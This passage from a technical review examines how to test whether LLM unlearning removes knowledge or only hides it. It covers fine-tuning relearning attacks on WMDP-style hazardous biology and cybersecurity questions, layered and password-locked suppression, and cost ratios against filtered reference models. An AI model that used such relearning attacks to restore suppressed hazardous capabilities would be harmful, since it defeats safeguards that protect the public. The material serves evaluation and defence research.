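Gradient difference and training on incorrect answers seem to have removed most of the invented dates, but they only hid the historical dates in Years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model quite superficially, so later training can easily reverse the change. They tested only one dataset of invented facts, but benchmarks like TOFU, which teach a model invented facts and then have it unlearn them, may make unlearning look better than it is.

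An earlier version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported the opposite result for the birthdays, with retraining recovering the information after these methods too. The name generator had produced a few duplicates, so some names appeared with two different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery mostly disappeared. It isn't obvious why a few repeated names had such a large effect, since they can't have supplied the answers to most of the questions. But an evaluator should check for duplicates before trusting a high recovery rate.

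Low recovery could also mean that the test is bad at finding hidden birthdays. Deeb and Roger checked this with a model that certainly still held them. They froze the second half of its layers while teaching it the birthdays, so the facts had to go into the first half. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The retain set consisted of other birthdays, which pushed the model to hide particular people's dates instead of suppressing the whole subject.

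After unlearning, the model got 35% of the forgotten birthdays right and 82% of the retained ones. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, about the same as for the retained ones. Building the model that hides the facts took many attempts, but recovering them by retraining did not. This recovery makes the low rates on Random Birthdays more convincing, though Deeb and Roger caution that knowledge hidden more naturally may behave differently.

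### Why unrelated facts return, and methods that prevent it

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) offer an explanation for why learning one date can bring back another. They had a small Llama model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, and compared the weight changes with those that affect other facts. By their measure, the update disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the fact about Paris. An update can make "Paris" less likely in many ways, including by damaging the model's idea of what a capital is. Training on other capitals then repairs that shared idea, which also restores the fact about Paris.

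They tested this with 50 unlearning runs on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. In each run, they recorded the accuracy reached before the loss on permitted text had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then retrained the model on other facts. Retraining restored accuracy at most to the recorded level, so it undid only the later, more disruptive unlearning. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, and all the runs used variants of their own method, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. The result could still explain why Deeb and Roger, who allowed much more damage, recovered nearly everything.

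Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, removes the dominant directions from each update, which is meant to spare such shared ideas. Their tests suggest that this works much better than earlier methods, particularly for biology. However, V contained only about 22 biology questions and 33 cybersecurity ones. With 22 four-option questions, the margin of error around chance is about 18 points.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses the same test on CIR and on its own addition, MCU. Besides the cybersecurity results, it reports results for Years and biology. The original model scored 68.4% on Years and 64.0% on biology. The last two columns compare these scores with accuracy after retraining. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is slightly different because they also retrain the original model.

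| Dataset and method | Before retraining | After retraining | Share of original accuracy | Same, with chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 94% | 91% |
| Years, RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 49% | 20% |
| Years, MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 45% | 14% |
| Biology, MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 92% | 87% |
| Biology, MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 41% | 4% |

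After correcting for chance, very little of the biology knowledge appears to survive the best methods, at least under this attack. The uncorrected shares would suggest that nearly half survives.

The biology result depends partly on how many dominant directions MCU removes. Accuracy after retraining was 26.4% when it removed eight and 36.7% when it removed two. The damage to other abilities also varied. On Years, RMU with CIR and MCU lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 57.2%, while the MLP Breaking version lowered it to 63.8%.

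*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) divides the facts by topic instead of at random. After its method, JensUn, had removed five topics, the attacker retrained the model on two of them. The model then correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600, and 9 after 1,000. A score of 9 out of 60 is low, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%. The rise could come from recall or from ordinary learning over a long attack.

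### Do the facts leak?

All of this assumes that T reveals nothing about V. Feng and colleagues challenged the assumption with TOFU-MCQ, 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it can't have known anything about these authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. The training and test questions were supposed to concern different people, so the training shouldn't have helped, but accuracy rose significantly.

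Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the data. For example, the model might predict an author's birthplace from their name, or pick out the correct options because they share a style. The model may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

Author overlap between the training and test sets is another possible source. TOFU-MCQ has ten questions about each author, so many test questions would concern authors from the training set unless the split kept each author's questions together. If the training set were 500 of the 2,000 questions chosen at random, about 92% of the remaining questions would share an author with at least one training question. With 100 training questions, the figure would be about 37%.

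Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that a rise in accuracy on V isn't always recall. The best reply is to run the same retraining on a never-taught reference and subtract its gain:

$$\text{net gain} = (s_{after} - s_{before}) - (n_{after} - n_{before}),$$

where $s$ is the scoped model's accuracy on V and $n$ is the never-taught model's. Suppose the scoped model rises from 0.30 to 0.62 and the never-taught model from 0.28 to 0.36. The net gain is $0.32 - 0.08 = 0.24$. The evaluator can correct the recovery rate in the same way by using the reference's final score in place of chance. If the original model scores 0.68, this gives

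$$\frac{0.62 - 0.36}{0.68 - 0.36} \approx 81\% .$$

Subtraction may slightly understate recall, because a model that already remembers an answer doesn't need a clue in the options.

Deeb and Roger ran this control for the birthdays, where leakage was least likely, but report no such control for the other three datasets. For WMDP's biology questions, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released could serve as the reference. For historical dates, an evaluator could choose recent events and use a model whose training data ended before they happened.

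Even without these controls, leakage is unlikely to explain most of the recovery. The MLP Breaking model with CIR and MCU was also retrained on the Years facts in T but reached only 30.9% on V. If T revealed the answers to V, this model should have improved more. This comparison is valid only if the model could still learn from T, which an evaluator can check by testing it on T after retraining. Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning unlearned models on biology samples restored their cybersecurity knowledge. The biology samples can hardly have taught the models cybersecurity, so the same suppression had probably affected both subjects.

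Some of the smaller gains may come from clues in the answer options. Looking at individual cybersecurity questions, Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which retraining had raised accuracy, but in only 1 of the other 7. This is too few questions to settle whether such clues explain the gains.

### When a model hides facts separately

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss hidden facts if unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the network. Training on T might then leave V suppressed.

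Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, built a partial version of this. They divided the forget set into groups A, B and C. The model first unlearned A while training to keep B and C, then unlearned A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearned all three. The aim was to make the model develop several separate ways of suppressing the facts, with A under the most of them. These are the accuracies of Zephyr-7B on WMDP after retraining on one group, first with multiple-choice questions and then with plain text:

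| Retrained on | Tested on | Ordinary RMU: questions / text | Layered RMU: questions / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.54 |
| B | C | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.54 |
| B | A | 0.41 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.44 |
| C | A | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.36 |

With layered RMU, an evaluator who retrained on multiple-choice questions from C and tested on A would get an accuracy of 0.26 and might conclude that the knowledge in A was gone. Retraining on plain text from C gave 0.36, and plain text from B gave 0.44. Evaluators should therefore try both formats and swap which group they test.

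Drawing a new random split after the developer has finished scoping should also help. T would then contain some facts from A, B and C, so retraining on it would probably weaken every layer of suppression. A new split wouldn't work against a method that hid each fact separately. Qian and colleagues found that their approach becomes harder to apply as the number of groups grows, because the model has to distinguish every group from every other, so using it to hide hundreds of facts separately may be impractical.

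The test would also fail on a model that resisted fine-tuning altogether. A commenter on Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that the test is possible only because making a model resist fine-tuning well seems hopeless. With such resistance, a developer could train a model to withhold dangerous information unless the prompt contained a password, and even someone with full access to the weights might fail to extract it.

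### Skills can't be split this way

The test works for dates because learning one date barely helps a model predict another. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example where this fails. Two programming tasks may have different solutions but still require many of the same abilities, such as writing a loop or tracking the value of a variable. Training on one task teaches part of the other, so a model that had really lost the ability to program would also improve on V.

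Retraining a model on part of a skill always teaches it some of that skill, which is why WMDP-Deduped leaves out skill-based questions. An evaluator could still test facts connected with a skill, such as the name of a programming command, but a model can forget many commands and still know how to program. To test the skill itself, the evaluator has to compare how much training the scoped model and one that was never taught the skill each need to reach the same level.

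## Comparing the cost of restoring a capability with the cost of teaching it

To test for a skill, the evaluator trains the scoped model until it performs as well as the original model did, trains a never-taught reference to the same level, and divides one cost by the other:

$$q = \frac{C_{scoped}}{C_{never}} .$$

$C$ can be the number of tokens, training steps or computing operations. Both models learn from the data, so information injection adds to both costs, and $q$ measures the scoped model's head start.

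In an invented example, the original model can explain what went wrong with 64% of failed cakes, while the scoped model and the reference both manage 20%. The scoped model gets back to 64% after training on 2 million tokens of new kitchen problems, and the reference needs 40 million to reach the same score. Then $q = 2/40 = 0.05$, and most of the skill was probably still in the weights. If the scoped model had needed 38 million tokens, $q$ would be 0.95, and this training would have shown no sign of a useful head start.

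Ratios in between are harder to interpret, partly because they depend on the target. Suppose the scoped model reaches 60% after 1 million tokens and 64% after 30 million, while the reference reaches 60% after 20 million and 64% after 40 million. The ratio is 0.05 at a target of 60% and 0.75 at a target of 64%, so a report should give $q$ for several targets. Evaluators should also search for good attack settings separately for each model, because a badly trained reference makes $q$ too low and a badly trained scoped model makes it too high.

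### The Deep Ignorance models

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained can serve as references because they have the same architecture and differ mainly in their training data. To filter that data, the team had another language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, and a small classifier could then select which of the others to discard.

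The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more terms. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main training phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase, which used more specialised and higher-quality text. The weak filter was the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. Each model has 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, some repeated to replace the filtered text.

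O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack on the filtered models and on unfiltered ones that they had treated with circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training. They used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, for two passes through the forget set, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier post-training methods had. They don't calculate $q$, but this suggests a value below about 0.1 for those methods. If the filtered models still hadn't caught up with the ordinary model when the attack ended, the true value is lower.

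Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly stopped the circuit breakers from working. This result is even clearer because such text teaches almost none of the tested biology, so the circuit-broken models must have recovered knowledge they already had.

A capability can be inexpensive to restore even when the ratio is near 1. The whole attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little, and expect good training data to be the main obstacle. An evaluator should report the absolute cost along with $q$,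 because a developer who releases open weights needs to know both.

The ratio also works poorly for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that a model needs precise knowledge to answer a scientific question but not to be rude. If a few examples can teach any model a tendency, the denominator of $q$ is tiny and the ratio isn't very informative.

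### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

In an open-book test, the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer, as in the 1,000 biology questions from O'Brien and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them from abstracts in the forget set, with instructions to make them hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it.

A capable reader who lacked the knowledge would be expected to succeed when given the passage, as the filtered models did. Failing a closed-book test and passing the open-book one is therefore consistent with removal. Casper's list of goals for scoping also allows a model to look things up.

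A developer may still want the model to fail the open-book test, for instance because it will run as an agent with web search. Removing knowledge can't ensure that. The developer has to impair the model's ability to use information about the subject, as circuit breakers did when O'Brien and colleagues added them to the filtered models. Filtering and circuit breakers together also resisted attacks better than either method alone, but every defence failed when an attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

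The comparison has to use closed-book questions. If the prompt includes the passage, the never-taught reference model may reach the target without any training. Dividing the training needed to restore the capability by the training needed to teach it would then mean dividing by zero.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the cost of relearning directly. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web text, with medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a close neighbour to keep. They compared three kinds of filtering:

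- Document filtering drops a whole document if a classifier considers it medical.
- Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them.
- Token removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Each model was fine-tuned on papers from PubMed, a biomedical archive, until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. The learning rate for each was the one that reached that level fastest. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered one needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the one unlearned with RMU, the loss-masked one needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with tokens removed needed 13 times as many.

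These correspond to $q$ values of about 0.67, 0.33 and 0.08 for the same RMU model. An evaluator who had only the document-filtered reference might conclude that RMU had removed a good part of the model's medical knowledge, whereas with the token-removal reference that knowledge appears to be merely hidden, and not deeply. Document filtering leaves medical sentences in documents mostly about other subjects, so its model has been taught some medicine. Token removal comes closer to removing all medical content, but it also leaves gaps in the text, which might slow later learning for reasons unrelated to medicine. It seems best to report both ratios.

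Before the fine-tuning attack, the RMU model was substantially worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. Its loss then dropped steeply almost as soon as the attack began, while the filtered models improved gradually. Ranking the models by their starting scores would therefore have given the wrong order for how much fine-tuning each needed to recover the capability.

The gap also grew with model size. Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training compute, and this share fell faster for RMU than for any of the filters. Testing a small stand-in model may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it would be in the full-sized model.

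Rathi and Radford's best-known number, a 7,000-fold slowdown, describes how little medicine their largest token-removal model learned during its original training. An ordinary model reached the same medical loss with about one 7,000th of the training compute. This doesn't imply that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much fine-tuning.

The trend with model size depends partly on the measure. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of training tokens needed for recovery rose with size in their protein models, the opposite of Rathi and Radford's result. But Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. If the original training grows tenfold and the number of tokens needed for recovery stays the same, the share falls by a factor of ten even though recovery is no easier. Comparing models of the same size, as $q$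 does, avoids this problem.

Maiwald and colleagues also report each cost as an interval, because they tested their models only every few hundred steps. Recovering the capability in a model with 3 billion weights cost between $47 and $79. An interval would suit $q$ too, especially when a scoped model recovers before the first test.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering needs accurate labels for an enormous amount of text, and it produces only one model, without the capability. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to store the unwanted knowledge in a known place and delete it afterwards. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as about that subject changes only the reserved weights. Those weights are switched off when the model trains on text labelled as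 safe, so it learns to do without them. Unlabelled text can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology. SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer. The team then fine-tuned the result on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model did:

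| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtered, biology articles only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtered, with medicine, chemistry and environment also removed | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

With the stricter filter as the reference, $q$ is about 0.14 for RMU and 1.0 for SGTM. The SGTM model also kept some of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it was slightly worse at general text, and a weaker model may relearn anything more slowly. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they stopped early to match its general performance. In that comparison, the later part of its recovery looked like that of the model trained with the weaker filter. Part of SGTM's apparent strength may therefore come from general damage to the model.

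*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) develops the idea into GRAM, which gives each restricted subject its own small module that the developer can switch on or off for different users. The team trained models with up to 5 billion weights and tested them after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. Models with the module removed resisted relearning the subject about as well as models trained on filtered data, and much better than models tested after unlearning.

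This test fixes the budget and measures how much capability returns, whereas $q$ fixes the target and measures the cost of reaching it. A fixed budget is useful when the reference would take too long to reach the target. But the result only applies to an attacker with that budget, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger budget to restore part of the capability even in filtered models.

### Ratios above 1

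Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step that lowered the probability the model assigned to some of the removed text. A model with about 1 billion weights trained this way needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens to match an unfiltered model, while one trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million.

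The table below puts three of these experiments on one scale, with the document-filtered model set to 1. The 1.8-billion-weight column uses results from Rathi and Radford, the 1.03-billion column from Glarou and Jaggi, and the 254-million column from Shilov and colleagues with their stricter filter.

| Method | Medicine, 1.8 billion | Medicine, 1.03 billion | Biology, 254 million |
|---|---|---|---|
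| RMU on an unfiltered model | 0.67 | – | 0.14 |
| RMU on a filtered model | – | 1.47 | – |
| Loss masking | 2.0 | – | – |
| Token removal | 8.7 | 2.16 | – |
| SGTM | – | – | 1.0 |
| Filtering plus training against the subject | – | 20.36 | – |

A ratio of 20 may reflect two effects, and it can't mean that the model is twenty times as ignorant as one that was never taught. Some of the excess may come from the extra training suppressing medical knowledge that the filter let through. The rest is probably resistance, meaning that training against the subject made it harder to learn. The developer may be happy with either effect, but only the first would count as removal.

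The 0.10 million tokens that the filtered model needed, roughly 75,000 words, also seem far too few to teach a model the medicine missing from 20 billion tokens of training. The target was the loss on PubMed papers of an unfiltered model that hadn't been fine-tuned on PubMed, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written.

In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the ordinary model had already trained on Wikipedia, so there was less new style to learn. Recovery took 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds of the number in the original training data. An evaluator can reduce the effect of style by briefly fine-tuning the original model on the attack data too and using its new score as the target. Questions about medicine would be better still, since a model can't answer them by imitating a journal's style.

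### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another model's outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether a model that behaves as if it was never taught a capability also relearns that capability the way an untaught model would learn it.

In one experiment, a model with 100 million weights was trained on English and Korean, and a reference model was trained on English alone. The bilingual model was then trained to reproduce the reference's output probabilities in both languages until they were almost identical. When both models were fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same reference, learned Korean at about the same speed as the reference.

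The results were similar for arithmetic, where the models kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division. This matters for the choice of test because arithmetic is a skill, which an evaluator couldn't have split into independent facts. The evaluator also couldn't have predicted from the models' pre-attack answers how much training relearning would take.

A developer who wants to remove a capability usually has no model that was never taught it to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. A student with fresh random weights, trained on the teacher's outputs, learned the permitted abilities but mostly not the hidden ones. In some cases its relearning curve came close to that of a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the teacher was worse, as with RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher got only 62% of permitted problems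 right and still got 6.8% of forbidden ones right.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They called this UNDO. If $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise, the student starts from

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N .$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts from random weights. Larger values of $\alpha$ slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for the repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of data filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute. This comparison is based on performance after attacks of a fixed length, so it doesn't convert directly into $q$.

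On WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88%. In that test, Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with other unlearning methods but not with a Gemma model trained on filtered data, so the result doesn't show how close UNDO came to actually removing the capability. They attribute the loss of general ability to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

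### Why zero information doesn't mean slow recovery

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no information about a subject doesn't necessarily take a long time to learn it.

Their simplest counterexample has one weight, $a$. The input $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the correct answer is $X$ itself, and the model outputs $aX$. At release $a = 0$, so the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

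$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 ,$$

whose gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$. One training step with a learning rate of 1 therefore moves $a$ to 1, and the model is perfect. It learns so quickly because the input already contains everything the task needs. Something similar could happen in a real model if its permitted knowledge nearly covers a removed skill.

They also built releases with identical outputs that recover at different speeds. They kept a Pythia model with 160 million weights fixed and added a small component for sorting news articles into four topics. It computes

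$$z = A(sBh) ,$$

where $h$ is the model's internal representation of an article, $B$ is a fixed matrix, $s$ is a fixed number, and $A$ is the part that the attacker trains. At release $A = 0$, so $z$ is zero for every article and contains no information about the topic, whatever the value of $s$. The attack always used the same learning rate and stopped after 500 steps:

| $s$ | Median steps to reach 70% accuracy |
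|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 | More than 500 |

Changing $s$ has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $s^2$. At $s = 0.02$, an attacker who raised the learning rate by a factor of 2,500 would recover the capability as quickly as at $s = 1$, so the smaller $s$ slows only an attacker who never adjusts the learning rate.

The problem runs in the other direction too, as another of their constructions shows. A single weight starts at zero and trains once on a secret answer, $+1$ or $-1$. It then trains 50 times on the harmless answer 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, it ends at

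$$0.1 \times 0.9^{50} \approx 0.0005$$

times the secret answer. The output is almost zero, but its sign still gives the secret away completely. Yet fine-tuning on the secret would take practically as long as starting from exactly zero, so $q$ would be about 1 with all the information still there.

Recovery speed alone therefore can't prove whether a model has lost a capability or only hides it. A low $q$ is good evidence against the claim that zero information survived, provided the reference is fair and both attacks are well tuned. A high $q$ is weaker evidence for that claim.

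### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then applied the same idea to the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. A language model's attention multiplies two sets of weights together, called queries and keys. Multiplying all the queries by a number $\alpha$ and dividing all the keys by it leaves every output unchanged. But it changes how far each training step moves the model, much as $s$ did. They fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions and averaged three runs:

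| Model | $\alpha$ | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Strongly filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strongly filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the unfiltered model slower than the untouched filtered one, though the unfiltered model had lost no knowledge. Rescaling also let the filtered model match the untouched unfiltered one on the training questions. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once one accounts for the effects of rescaling.

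That conclusion goes further than Rosati and colleagues' data. The test had only 100 new questions, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, and the attack was short, with one optimiser and one learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues' attack was more than thirty times as long and used scientific documents instead of exam questions. Rosati and colleagues never ran the unfiltered model with a rescaling meant to speed it up, so its best time is unknown. Even without the rescaling, it finished 6 points ahead of the faster filtered model on new questions. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget, which seems right.

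Their test on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, shows more directly how rescaling can affect $q$. They taught the model to recognise four news topics and then scrubbed two of them. Relearning the missing topics took about 252 steps, averaged over three runs. The same pretrained model without the topic training needed about 75 steps, which gives a $q$ of about 3.4. In one of the runs, rescaling the scrubbed model's attention weights reduced the relearning time from 280 steps to 25, and so reduced $q$ from about 3.7 to 0.33. The rescaling did not change the model's outputs or the representations that the team examined.

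The reference has to match the scoped model in everything except the missing capability. The reference used here wasn't an ideal match, because it was also much worse at the topics the scrubbed model had kept. A randomly initialised network would have been a worse reference. It failed to learn the task in 1,000 steps, so using it would put $q$ below about 0.25 even before rescaling.

Nobody applied the rescaling to the BERT reference, whose training might have sped up just as much. An evaluator should try several rescalings on both models, along with the usual search over learning rates and optimisers, and calculate $q$ from the successful attack that needed the least training on each.
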